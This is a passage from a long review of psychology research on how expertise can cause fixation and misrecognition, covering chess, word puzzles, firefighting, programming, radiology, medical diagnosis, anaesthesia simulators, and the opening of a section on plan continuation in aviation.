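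On any of these accounts, the better players found the better solution because they knew the rare patterns as well as the common ones. Bilalić and colleagues conclude, "The way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." That follows for chess players ranked by their results, but not for an operator whose experience is almost entirely of jams, because she has strengthened the common pattern and learned very little that could compete with it.

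Recent research has mostly studied the effect in other tasks. Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, used word puzzles with misleading associations and report that telling people to forget particular items helped keep them from getting stuck. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* applies the idea to probability problems. It describes earlier work by Weber and colleagues in which many people received easy counts, such as "30 of these 885 stops", and made the problem harder by converting them into the percentages they had learned to calculate with.

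*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) revisited an earlier study of when experts trust their intuition. As the title indicates, the answer varied with both the task and the player's level. The paper did not repeat the experiments with hidden mates, so Sheridan and Reingold's study is a closer check on those.

### When the familiar answer is wrong

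The smothered mate won the game, so the players who settled for it had read the position correctly and only chosen a slower win. An operator making the same kind of error would see a real jam and clear it with three retries when one nudge would have been enough. If the operator had misrecognised the situation, there would be no jam, and the familiar response would fail or do damage.

On three of their four boards, Sheridan and Reingold made the familiar move a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. No expert chose it on any of these boards, and most novices avoided it too. Both groups looked at the familiar corner early and then looked elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder, unlike a move that is merely second-best, gives players a reason to look for another move, because they see it fail when they work out the opponent's reply.

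The contrast rests on a single board with a good familiar move. Every player saw it before the three boards where the familiar move was a blunder, so some players may have grown more suspicious as they went along. Experts also don't always notice that a familiar move is bad. In one position from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move loses by force, yet a quarter of the top group, a third of the Masters and nearly nine in ten Candidate Masters failed to find the best move. The reply that refutes the familiar move may have been harder to see than on Sheridan and Reingold's boards, though neither study compared the two. Feedback is not always enough, either. In Luchins's extinction problem, anyone who did the sum could see that the formula gave 42 instead of 25, but many people still did not find the subtraction.

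A few of Sheridan and Reingold's players did mistake a position for a familiar checkmate that was not there. The researchers interviewed the 16 players who had chosen the good but second-best move. Two of the 17 experts and four of the 17 novices had not ruled out that it led to checkmate, and one of the experts admitted having been wrong to think it did. The difference is far too small to settle whether experts are more or less prone to this mistake, but it gives no sign that they are more prone.

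Chess also makes a wrong idea unusually easy to test. All the pieces are in view and the rules fix what each can do, so a player can often discover that a move fails by imagining it. The warehouse operator could not have discovered the problem with her retry by imagining it.

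## Experiments in which knowledge made people do worse

The chess players who missed the shorter mate played far below their usual standard, but weaker players who saw the same board missed it too. To show that knowledge can make people do worse than those who know less, an experimenter has to give both groups the same task and find that the more knowledgeable group performs worse. Several well-known studies seem to show this, but not all of them do.

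In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer after changing the rules. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) lists the study among those in which novices can surpass experts, because the experts found it harder to adapt to a new bidding procedure. But according to Bilalić and colleagues, the experts still played the modified game better than the novices did. They add that changes to the deep structure of the game hurt the experts more, while changes to its appearance hurt the novices more.

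Suppose, to use invented scores, that modifying the game lowers the experts' score from 80 to 60 and the novices' from 40 to 35. The experts lose four times as many points, though they also had more points to lose. They still score far higher than the novices, so an expert would be the better partner even after the change.

### Baseball fans and word puzzles

The clearest example comes from word puzzles. Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, gave people three words and asked for a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some puzzles could mislead baseball fans. The answer for "plate", "broken" and "shot" is "glass", but a fan who sees "plate" may think of "home plate", and "home" also fits "broken". Only "shot" rules out "home", and it appeared 12.5 seconds after "plate". People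 then had 30 seconds to find an answer.

Wiley tested 24 students and split them by their score on a 45-question baseball quiz. The upper half scored 15 to 32, so they were at most knowledgeable fans. The lower half still recognised all the baseball terms in the puzzles. In a second experiment with 40 volunteers, she gave half of them what she called a short-term memory task, which made them rehearse wrong answers to the upcoming puzzles. The table gives the share of puzzles each group solved at the first attempt.

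| Group | Neutral puzzles | Misleading puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, less baseball knowledge | 50% | 40% |
| First experiment, more baseball knowledge | 50% | 15% |
| Second experiment, less knowledge, no rehearsal | 53% | 46% |
| Second experiment, more knowledge, no rehearsal | 64% | 27% |
| Second experiment, less knowledge, after rehearsal | 58% | 32% |
| Second experiment, more knowledge, after rehearsal | 58% | 36% |

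The baseball fans did as well as the others on neutral puzzles and much worse on misleading ones. In the first experiment, they gave a wrong answer related to baseball on 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Their knowledge didn't help them even when the baseball meaning was correct. They solved 38% of those puzzles, and the others solved 40%.

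Rehearsing the wrong answers lowered the less knowledgeable group's performance to about the fans' level, but had no significant effect on the fans. Wiley concludes that the fans' own knowledge had already brought the wrong answers to mind. This is good evidence about the mechanism, because she produced much the same trouble in people without special knowledge.

Wiley also had everyone try the puzzles again, either immediately or after about ten minutes of other tasks. The break helped the less knowledgeable group, while the fans improved more without one. Wiley suggests that a recently planted idea fades with time, whereas a fan's knowledge brings the wrong answer back whenever the puzzle reappears, so the fan has to keep suppressing it. Her results support this only weakly. Among fans who had not rehearsed wrong answers, those who retried immediately solved 56% of the neutral puzzles they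 had missed, while those who took a break solved 21%. Neutral puzzles have nothing to do with baseball, so something other than baseball knowledge must have caused that difference, and with only five people in each group it may have been chance.

The fans took longer on average to finish the misleading puzzles, though the difference was not statistically reliable in either experiment. They took 31.4 seconds against 23.0 for the others in the first experiment, and 27.8 against 25.7 in the second experiment without rehearsal. These times include everything up to the end of typing an answer, so a fan could have thought of "home" at once and then spent half a minute trying to dismiss it. Wiley's experiments therefore show that knowledge can produce more errors, but not that it makes people commit sooner.

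### Firefighters who reversed their predictions

Fire tends to spread uphill and with the wind. If the wind blows downhill, the direction of the fire depends on which influence is stronger. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked expert firefighters to predict the spread of simulated bushfires. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when the wind blew downhill.

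In a second experiment, the researchers presented some fires as ones the crew had to control and others as back-burns, which crews light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. A fire's purpose does not affect how it spreads, but the experts expected a back-burn to climb the slope against the wind and an identical fire that had to be controlled to run downhill with the wind. Only one of these predictions was correct. The novices' predictions did not depend on the fire's purpose.

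The experts had probably learned this from their work. Crews light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope tends to matter more, and most of the fires they fight burn in strong winds. Each label brought to mind what usually happens in that kind of fire. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues report in *Expertise in the management of bushfires* that expert firefighters sometimes underestimate the importance of terrain, as one would expect of people who have mostly fought wind-driven fires.

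The fire experiment is closer to misrecognition than the word puzzles are. The experts had information about the wind and the slope, but they treated the fire as a familiar kind and predicted what that kind usually does. The comparison with novices is harder to interpret, because novices can be consistent without being accurate. A novice who always expects fire to follow the wind will ignore the label and still be wrong whenever the slope has the stronger effect.

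Ordinary volunteers can acquire the same habit in the laboratory. In one series of experiments, they learned to sort shapes into two categories, and the colour of a shape indicated which of two partial rules would work for it. When the experimenters later switched the colours, people tended to apply the rule that went with the colour, even when it gave the wrong category. The habit was absent only when people learned the task quickly and became very good at it. Lewandowsky and Kirsner suggest that expertise may consist of separate pieces of knowledge, some of which contradict each other. If so, an expert may know the right answer but not use it because the situation brings another piece of knowledge to mind.

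### Programmers, X-rays and false memories

Researchers can use computer programs to make a familiar kind of problem unfamiliar without changing the subject. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich propose that expert programmers know many "plans", or stock pieces of code for common jobs, and conventions for combining them. One plan keeps a running total by adding each new number to a variable. A program can break the conventions by using an unusual plan or by making one piece of code do two jobs, and still run.

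Soloway and Ehrlich asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in a missing line in a program. The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on conventional programs, but on unconventional ones they dropped to about the novices' level.

According to Wiley, Beth Adelson found in 1984 that expert programmers were worse than novices at recognising programs they had just analysed. Adelson's explanation is that novices remember how a program works, step by step, while experts remember what it does. An expert who has understood a program may have little need to remember its exact wording.

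In a 1988 experiment by Myles-Worsley, Johnston and Simons, expert radiologists were better than novices at remembering X-rays with unusual features, which would matter for a diagnosis, but noticeably worse at recognising normal X-rays they had seen before.

Experts can also remember things that never appeared. Castel (2007) found that expertise can lead people to recall items from their field that were not on the list, and attributes this to associations built up through experience. In a 1984 baseball experiment that Wiley cites, knowledgeable readers were more likely than novices to pick out sentences that followed from a text but were not in it. An operator who has cleared hundreds of jams might similarly report seeing two parcels touching when they were not. Interviews after an incident would then be an unreliable record of what was on the screen.

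However, the fault may lie in judging why something feels familiar, rather than in memory itself. In *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, experts more often said that they had seen a logo from their field earlier in the experiment, whether or not they had. They remembered these logos as well as others, but found it hard to tell whether a logo felt familiar from the experiment or from before it. They did not make these errors with new photographs of games, which they could not have known beforehand, and they remembered more of the photographs from their own field.

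### How practice teaches people what to ignore

A beginner who doesn't know which features matter has to inspect all of them. With practice, she learns which ones never affect the right answer and stops inspecting them, which makes her faster without making her less accurate. Then she meets a new kind of case that differs from the familiar one only in a feature she no longer inspects. The case looks ordinary to her, so no surprise prompts her to reconsider.

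With practice, people learn to ignore the parts of a task that haven't mattered, which psychologists call learned selective attention. Haider and Frensch studied this in *The Role of Information Reduction in Skill Acquisition* (1996) by asking people to check whether strings of letters followed the alphabet. A number in the string told them how many letters to skip, and errors occurred only at this gap. At first people checked the whole string, so longer strings took longer. As they practised, length mattered less and less because they learned to check only the gap. Someone who checks only the gap will miss an error elsewhere in the string.

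People may learn to ignore a feature that occasionally matters. Bilalić and colleagues cite work by Schneider and Fisk in which people developed automatic responses to stimuli that were mostly, but not completely, consistent. The warehouse operator could likewise stop checking the force reading, even though it occasionally indicates a new fault.

Wiley collects several findings that experts inspect less than novices do. Expert radiologists spend less time on an X-ray and look at fewer places on it. Experts in auditing and financial analysis use less of the available information. Experienced managers working on simulated business problems often jumped to a solution before they had seen the whole problem. This is some of the best evidence here that experts commit early. But none of these findings shows that experts were wrong more often, since people who know where to look should need to look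 at less.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe hid a picture of a gorilla in a chest scan that radiologists were searching for small lumps. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average lump. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of 25 people without medical training saw the gorilla either, so the experiment provides no evidence that expertise made people worse at noticing it.

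In *The Invisible 800-Pound Gorilla* (2023), Robson and Tangen placed a gorilla in one of the prints that professional fingerprint analysts and novices were comparing. The analysts were more likely than the novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen do not regard this as a flaw, because the gorilla had almost no bearing on whether the prints matched, and ignoring irrelevant marks is part of an analyst's job. Missing a mark that helped tell the prints apart would be a flaw. The experiment shows that skilled people can filter out something large and strange, but not that they would filter out something that should change their answer.

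### Were these people outside their own field?

Bilalić and colleagues object that several of these studies tested experts on tasks outside their expertise. On their view, bridge with new rules is a new game, and knowing baseball does not make anyone an expert at word puzzles. They say the same of a 1995 study by Hecht and Proffitt, in which waitresses and bartenders judged the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container less accurately than people with less experience of serving drinks. The waitresses and bartenders were experts at carrying full glasses without spilling, which is a different skill.

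The objection is right that superior performance in one field transfers little to others. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call this one of the main findings about expertise. But lack of transfer would only make experts as bad as everyone else, so it does not explain why baseball fans did worse than people who knew less about baseball.

The objection also applies to some studies much better than to others.

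| Task | Did those with more knowledge do worse than those with less? | Was the task part of their expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles with baseball terms | Yes | No |
| Water level in a tilted container | Yes | No, though they handled full glasses at work |
| Bridge with changed rules | No, they lost more but stayed ahead | Partly |
| Unconventional programs | No, they drew level | Yes |
| Predicting the spread of a fire | They were less consistent, but not necessarily less accurate | Yes |
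| Recognising programs or normal X-rays | Yes | The material was, but the memory test was not |
| Noticing a large gorilla in a fingerprint | Yes | The material was, but the gorilla was irrelevant |
| Applying a new tax rule | Yes | Yes |

The 1991 tax study by Marchant and colleagues is the hardest to explain with the objection. Wiley reports that expert accountants and novices read about a law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly, even though they had just read about it. A new tax law is less like a new game than new rules in bridge are, because tax law changes often and keeping up with it is part of an accountant's job.

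Wiley accepts part of the objection, noting that she did not test creative problem solving within the experts' own field and that her results may not carry over to it. She cites a study by Jansson and Smith as a sign that they might. Advanced design students had to design a spill-proof coffee mug without a mouthpiece, and those who had seen an example with a mouthpiece were much more likely to include one anyway. This shows that trained people can become fixated in their own field, but the students got the idea from the example, and the study did not compare them with novices.

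The objection may be right about expertise but still be of little help to a robot operator. If engineers retrain the robot's policy overnight, some of what she knows about its failures may no longer apply. In Bilalić and colleagues' terms, she is then no longer an expert at this task. Someone playing bridge under new rules knows that the rules have changed, but the operator has no sign that she is outside her field, because the screen and the robot look the same as before.

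### Entrenchment and adaptation

Sternberg wrote in 1996 that an expert can become "so entrenched in a point of view" that it is hard to see things differently. Erik Dane developed this idea in *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility* (2010). He defines cognitive entrenchment as high stability in a person's schemas, the organised knowledge she uses to interpret her field. Stable schemas make routine work quick and reliable but make it harder to adapt when the work changes. Dane argues that experts are less likely to become entrenched if they work in a changing environment or pay attention to matters outside their field.

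Bilalić and colleagues set out the opposite case, that people should become harder to trap in a stereotyped response as they gain expertise, as the chess results suggest. With experience, people learn a wider range of responses and learn to tell apart situations that look the same to a beginner. Their knowledge also lets them take in details faster and hold more of the problem in mind, which leaves more capacity for looking ahead.

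The two views disagree less than they seem to. Dane argues that entrenchment depends on how varied an expert's work is, and Bilalić and colleagues base their case on experts who have learned fine distinctions, which requires cases that differ. Both would expect someone who has met many kinds of problem to adapt well. They differ more over experts with varied experience who then face a change in the rules. The tax study supports Dane on this point, since the accountants presumably knew many deductions and when each applied, and still did worse than novices. The bridge results fit both views, because the expert players had more trouble adapting but still won. One tax study is limited evidence, and I would not call either view established for experts at work. The bridge and chess results do, however, contradict the general claim that experience makes people rigid.

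### When a reversal has occurred

In the word puzzles and the tax study, people's knowledge led them to a specific wrong answer. A new situation alone wasn't enough to cause this. The fire chiefs at the burning pumping station, for example, had no familiar answer to mislead them.

To outperform experts, novices also have to be capable of doing the task. Wiley names this as a condition of her result, and her task met it because anyone can search for a word that goes with "plate". When a task takes training, novices are likely to fail for lack of it. People without medical training could not have read the chest scan better than the radiologists, whatever the radiologists overlooked.

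In memory and attention experiments, a further condition for experts doing worse than novices is that the test rewards details experts have good reason to discard. Losing those details is harmless until one of them is needed to tell an unusual situation from a familiar one. A gap between two parcels is such a detail, and a new operator could see it as easily as an experienced one. An odd force reading would be harder for a new operator to recognize, because they may not know what a normal one looks like.

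## Wrong first diagnoses in clinics and control-room simulators

Doctors diagnose within their own field, often in a hurry, and the evidence reaches them a piece at a time. A diagnosis can therefore go wrong at three points. The doctor can form a wrong first diagnosis, fail to look for evidence against it, or see that evidence and explain it away.

In the second failure, known in medicine as premature closure, a doctor stops considering other diagnoses once she has found one. The third, a kind of fixation, is keeping a first diagnosis after evidence against it becomes available. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, so their figures are hard to compare.

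Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discusses a case in which the first diagnosis was reasonable. A 44-year-old man went to hospital with a headache and difficulty finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy pointed to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made this their provisional diagnosis and treated him with steroids and a second drug, and he felt better. Over the following months, repeated scans showed the masses growing, but nobody reconsidered the diagnosis. After four months he came back disoriented and barely able to use language, and a second biopsy found a brain tumour.

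By then the doctors were treating the provisional diagnosis as certain and recording it that way in their notes. The patient's improvement on steroids had seemed to confirm it, but Newman-Toker points out that steroids also relieve the symptoms of some brain tumours.

### Typical and untypical cases

How often the first diagnosis is wrong depends heavily on how typical the patient's symptoms are. Newman-Toker cites work by Lever and colleagues in which hospital staff missed 4% of strokes with traditional symptoms and 64% of those without. These figures don't separate experienced staff from beginners. They also don't show that staff confidently mistook the missed strokes for something else, since odd symptoms may have left them unsure.

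In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (1988), Norman, Brooks and colleagues compared doctors at three levels of experience. They showed 100 slides of common skin conditions to six first-year residents (doctors in training) in family medicine, six general practitioners and six dermatologists, and asked them to diagnose each slide as quickly as possible. Each of the 20 conditions appeared in two typical and three atypical slides. The table's error rates for typical and atypical slides are approximate because they are calculated from the overall rates and the ratio reported in the paper.

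| | Residents | General practitioners | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on all slides | 44% | 33% | 14.5% |
| Errors on typical slides | about 34% | about 27% | about 11% |
| Errors on atypical slides | about 51% | about 37% | about 17% |
| Average time for a wrong answer | 12.2 seconds | 15.3 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Average time to say "don't know" | 19.3 seconds | 24.4 seconds | 26.3 seconds |

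Every group made roughly one and a half times as many errors on atypical slides as on typical ones, and the dermatologists did far better than the residents on both. If experience mainly strengthened the common pattern, that ratio should have been higher in the more experienced groups.

The response times also weigh against the idea that experts misread cases quickly. Dermatologists gave correct answers slightly faster than residents did, at 7.7 seconds against 9.0, but their wrong answers took an average of 17.5 seconds, the longest of the three groups. Norman and colleagues conclude that haste and carelessness do not explain the errors. However, the slides that dermatologists got wrong were presumably hard ones, which would take anyone longer, and the average could include a few quick, confident mistakes. The atypical slides also showed unusual examples of common conditions, and the study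 did not include rare conditions that look like common ones.

In a follow-up experiment, seeing a slide just once, at least four weeks earlier, improved general practitioners' diagnoses. They misdiagnosed 48% of the atypical slides they had seen before, compared with 60% of the new ones. On typical slides, the earlier viewing reduced errors from 46% to 31%.

In *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component*, Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1996) measured reading speed instead of accuracy. They named a disease to 30 final-year medical students and 30 family physicians, then described a patient one statement at a time and asked whether the patient had that disease. Some patients had a typical background for the disease, some had typical symptoms, and some had both or neither.

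Physicians read faster than students, and atypical cases slowed both groups by about the same amount. From the fully typical to the fully atypical cases, reading time rose from 190 to 232 milliseconds per word for physicians and from 230 to 268 for students. Both groups put the probability of the named disease at about 41% when the case was fully atypical. So the physicians did not rush past details that didn't fit. They did read typical symptoms especially quickly after a typical background, a combination that a good look-alike case would offer. Students did not show this effect, though the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

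Custers and colleagues also included a few patients who had a different disease from the one named. Students and physicians both quickly rejected the named disease for these patients, and the physicians put its probability at only 8%. But most of these cases looked nothing like the named disease. In one that did, the researchers named iron-deficiency anaemia but described a patient with pernicious anaemia, which has a different cause. So many people apparently confused the two that the researchers excluded the case. It was the closest look-alike in the experiment, and they do not report whether students or physicians made the mistake more often.

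### Contrary evidence in plain view

In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues recorded how people handled contrary evidence after reading it. They gave real cases of children's heart disease to 12 people at the University of Minnesota, who thought aloud as they read each file. In two of the cases, early findings pointed strongly to a common disease and later ones counted against it. Everyone had to read the findings in the same order, so nobody could miss the contrary evidence by not looking for it.

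In the first case, the patient had a narrowing just below the aortic valve, the valve through which blood leaves the heart for the body. Narrowing of the valve itself is more common and produces a similar murmur, but a narrowed valve usually clicks as it opens, and according to the file there was no click. In the second case, the veins from the lungs all led to the wrong side of the heart. The heart sounds were those of a much more common defect, a hole between the two upper chambers, but the child's skin was slightly blue, which a hole alone would not explain.

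| Group | Patients with such diseases treated before | Correct in first case | Correct in second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four students | 25 to 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Four trainees | about 150 | 2 | 2 |
| Two senior fellows | about 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Two faculty cardiologists | 5,000 to 10,000 | 2 | 2 |

All eight people who got the first case wrong diagnosed a narrowed valve, so their final answers alone would not show that they had dealt with the missing click in different ways. Two students wrongly believed it was a sign of a narrowed valve. Another student and a trainee did not connect it with the diagnosis. The remaining four, including both fellows, recognised that it counted against a narrowed valve but explained it away or overrode it.

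Two of the four made their choice because they believed that a narrowed valve enlarges the aorta and that the enlarged aorta then causes the click. When an X-ray showed an enlarged aorta, they stopped worrying about the click, and the student among them suggested that whoever examined the patient might have been mistaken about it. But a narrowed valve causes the click and the enlargement separately, so finding one does not establish the other. Their introductory textbook had stated or strongly implied the wrong version, so their apparent stubbornness came partly from applying what they had been taught.

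Six of the eight never mentioned the correct disease while working on the case. All six could describe it in interviews afterwards, but nothing in the case had brought it to mind.

Fixation on the first idea explains less of the second case. Only one person's final diagnosis was a hole between the chambers and nothing else. She had considered the correct disease and had seen that the blue skin counted against a hole, but she wrongly believed that a child with the correct disease could not reach the age of five. Four others dropped the diagnosis of a hole when an X-ray showed a shadow typical of a third disease, and settled on that disease instead. They included both fellows, who had correctly noted that the blue skin counted against the third disease too. The four went wrong because they followed the latest strong cue.

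The two faculty cardiologists both solved the two cases, but they worked differently. In the first case, as soon as the evidence suggested a narrowing, one listed all three places where it might be. The other committed himself at once: "Until proved otherwise, now, he must have valvular aortic stenosis." He dropped that diagnosis at the next item in the file, which reported no click. He had committed himself as quickly as anyone, but this did no harm because he knew exactly what a narrowed valve should sound like.

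The study had only two people in each of the top groups, so it cannot show how performance changes between 400 patients and 5,000. It does give a reason to doubt that committing quickly to a diagnosis is a good measure of error. The danger of an operator's quick diagnosis depends on how she responds when the next reading doesn't fit it.

### Who changes their mind

Eva, Link and colleagues (2010), in *Swapping Horses Midstream*, studied changes of diagnosis in a much larger group, 256 practising physicians. They showed the physicians a simulated patient with possible coronary heart disease, and asked for a first impression halfway through and a diagnosis at the end. They varied several factors in combination (a factorial experiment) to separate the effect of each.

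Some physicians first thought of something other than heart disease but switched to it by the end. According to a summary by the physician Lin, less experienced and more experienced physicians made this switch about equally often, so experience apparently didn't affect whether they kept their first impression. But these physicians were switching to a common and dangerous disease that every doctor has learned to suspect. Experience might matter more when a rare condition looks like a common one and the physician has to switch from the common explanation to the rare one.

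Earlier research had also found that premature closure was equally common at every level of training. Its harm may still differ between levels. On ordinary cases, experts who stop at their first diagnosis will be right more often than novices who do the same, because experts' first diagnoses are more often correct. Experts may lose that advantage on a case that only resembles a common disease, because the common disease comes to mind first.

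Experts can revise their first ideas when someone makes them work through the evidence. Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, gave ten cases to nine kidney specialists and six residents. From the presenting features and some context, the specialists got 31% of first diagnoses right and the residents 40%. After analysing the rest of the data by a prescribed method, the specialists got 66% right and the residents 70%, so the specialists improved at least as much. However, both groups had more information the second time and were following instructions, so the study does not show that either would have reconsidered unprompted.

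Physicians may change their minds less often on their own. In an experiment reported in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, they changed their first diagnosis in 15.5% of responses and became slightly more certain on average. Many of the first diagnoses may have been correct, so a low rate of change is not in itself a fault.

### What happens to the time spent

A wrong first diagnosis could shorten or lengthen the time a person spends on a case. If she settles on it too early, which is called premature closure, she should pay less attention to the rest of the case and finish sooner. If it competes with a better diagnosis, she should take longer. Researchers have usually inferred premature closure from indirect signs, such as an incomplete list of the patient's problems. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it in *Premature closure underlies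 bias in medical diagnosis in students* by timing how long people spent on each part of a case.

In one study, 58 fourth-year medical students received 12 written cases. Some versions included a striking but misleading detail at the beginning or the end. In one case the patient had cirrhosis of the liver, and the misleading detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which could suggest that the cancer had returned.

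| Version of the case | Average accuracy score (0 to 1) | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading detail | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Misleading detail at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Misleading detail at the end | 0.17 | 0.46 |

An early misleading detail made students less accurate and about 11% faster. A late one also reduced accuracy, but its effect on time was not statistically significant. The students seem to have found an answer early and then skimmed the rest, which is consistent with premature closure. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have read the rest of the case only to confirm their first idea. The researchers had also told them to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often correct, which may have produced some of the effect. Norman, the dermatology study's lead author, agrees in his commentary *The stories the data can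 tell* (2026) that the results fit premature closure, but he warns more generally that the link between such data and theory is tenuous.

The experiment included no experienced physicians, and the students did not do well on these cases even without a misleading detail. Al Essa and colleagues think people are open to such errors because they lack knowledge. They cite earlier experiments in which misleading information did not affect physicians who knew which findings distinguish look-alike diseases.

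One such experiment tested 62 residents in internal medicine at a Dutch hospital. The residents first judged suggested diagnoses for a set of cases. Then they diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled diseases they had just seen but had other causes. Recently seen diseases come to mind easily, and psychologists call the errors this causes availability bias. Finally, the residents took a rapid test of whether they knew which findings go with which disease.

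Residents who scored in the lower half on knowledge of discriminating findings mistook an average of 0.97 of the four cases for a disease they had just seen, compared with 0.35 for those in the upper half. The two halves had similar clinical experience, so experience did not explain the difference. The experiment did not compare residents with senior physicians, and it did not assign knowledge at random, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits what Feltovich and colleagues saw in the cardiologist who settled on a diagnosis early but dropped it at once.

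Both halves of the resident group took longer over cases that resembled the earlier ones, whereas the students decided faster when misled by an early detail. The residents had more training, and their bias came from previous patients instead of from the first lines of the case. Either difference could explain the opposite results, as could the advice to trust first impressions. The evidence so far does not show that people generally decide faster when influenced by a wrong idea.

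### Emergencies in a simulator

In a simulator, people can order tests and try treatments, so researchers can see whether they look for contrary evidence. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* reports a trial in which researchers gave some physicians a wrong initial diagnosis of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Of the 21 physicians who did not receive it, 20 reached the correct diagnosis. Of the 23 who did, 15 reached the correct diagnosis, six kept pulmonary embolism and two chose another diagnosis.

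The researchers also counted how many physicians either reached the correct diagnosis or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They stopped the trial early, partly because they were unlikely to find a difference on this combined measure. The wrong label may have misled some physicians without stopping them from ordering the relevant test, which would point to the third failure rather than the second. Physicians in each group had similar years of practice, and the researchers did not test whether experience affected the result.

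The best-known simulator study of fixation involves a breathing problem under anaesthesia. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) analyses Rudolph's observations of 39 advanced residents, each of whom took over the care of a simulated 29-year-old woman needing her appendix out. Her blood oxygen began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung and too little muscle relaxant were all plausible causes, but there was evidence against each. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, and no treatment for the other conditions would help for long.

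| How the residents worked | Number | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| "Vagabonds" | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The 11 fixated residents quickly settled on a plausible diagnosis and kept returning to it, often repeating the same treatment step, even though they had considered nearly four diagnoses on average. The 17 "vagabonds" failed in the opposite way. They considered more diagnoses than anyone else but moved from one to the next before they had done enough to rule any of them out. The successful residents considered slightly fewer diagnoses than the vagabonds and tested each more thoroughly.

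Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to explain these patterns. In the model, a doctor acts on her leading diagnosis, and each action produces new evidence. If the diagnosis is wrong, that evidence counts against it. But the more plausible the diagnosis seems to her, the less weight she gives to new evidence, so the diagnosis keeps becoming more plausible to her. This loop can produce fixation. Morrison and colleagues argue that some self-reinforcement is also necessary. This makes sense because a doctor who never gains confidence in a diagnosis will abandon it before she has tested it.

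The model shows how fixation could arise, but it is weaker evidence of how it did arise in the residents. Earlier research did not establish how steeply attention to evidence falls as confidence grows, so the modellers had to try different values. The study is also limited as evidence about experienced people misreading rare events, because all the participants were at about the same stage of training and the scenario had several tempting wrong diagnoses instead of one much more common than the rest.

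Nuclear engineers have used a scenario closer to one in which the cue that distinguishes one fault from another is missing. In a simulator study at Halden in Norway, licensed control-room crews had to diagnose a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor's water turns a separate supply of water into steam. A rupture lets radioactive water into the steam side, so a radiation signal usually reveals it. The crews faced one version of the accident with that signal and one without it. Because all the crews were licensed, the study compares two versions of a fault, not experts with novices.

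*Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* (1992) tested ten anaesthesia residents, ten faculty anaesthetists and ten anaesthetists in private practice on a series of computer-simulated emergencies. Of the 30, 63% made fixation errors or failed to revise a plan when cues did not fit it. That figure combines the three groups, so it cannot show whether experienced anaesthetists were more or less likely to fixate. In one emergency, the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. All the experienced anaesthetists recognised this, but two residents misinterpreted the discriminating cue, the absence of carbon dioxide in the patient's breath.

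A severe allergic reaction was much harder to diagnose, and only 40% of the participants got it right. Those who gathered more information were right more often. This suggests that failing to look for evidence caused some of the wrong diagnoses, although participants who already suspected the right diagnosis may also have known better what to look for.

*The response of anesthesia trainees to simulated critical incidents* examined detecting a problem separately from correcting it. More experienced trainees were better at correcting problems overall, but experience made no significant difference to how they detected them. Individuals varied so widely that experience had no significant effect on how they corrected any single problem.

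## Plan continuation in aviation

The anaesthesia residents who fixated had the wrong explanation almost from the start, but a pilot can also begin with the right one and keep it too long. Suppose a captain plans to land before a thunderstorm reaches the airport. The plan is sensible when she makes it, but the storm gets there first and she lands in it anyway. Psychologists call this plan continuation, which means carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to require a different one.

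Some crews continue a planned approach because they don't see that conditions have changed. Others see the change but continue because they think they can cope or because turning away would take extra time and money. Only the crews who miss the change have misrecognised the situation, for example by treating an airport under a storm as one the storm hasn't reached. The others have understood the situation and chosen to continue, perhaps unwisely. An observer on the ground can't tell which has happened, because the aircraft keeps descending in both cases.

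### What the accident figures count

Several figures are cited for plan continuation in aviation safety, and they are shares of different things. One set comes from *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. American airlines had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB carried out major investigations of 75 and cited the crew's actions in 37. Its reviewers identified 302 errors in those 37 accidents and classed 51 as tactical decision errors, which occurred in 25 of the accidents.

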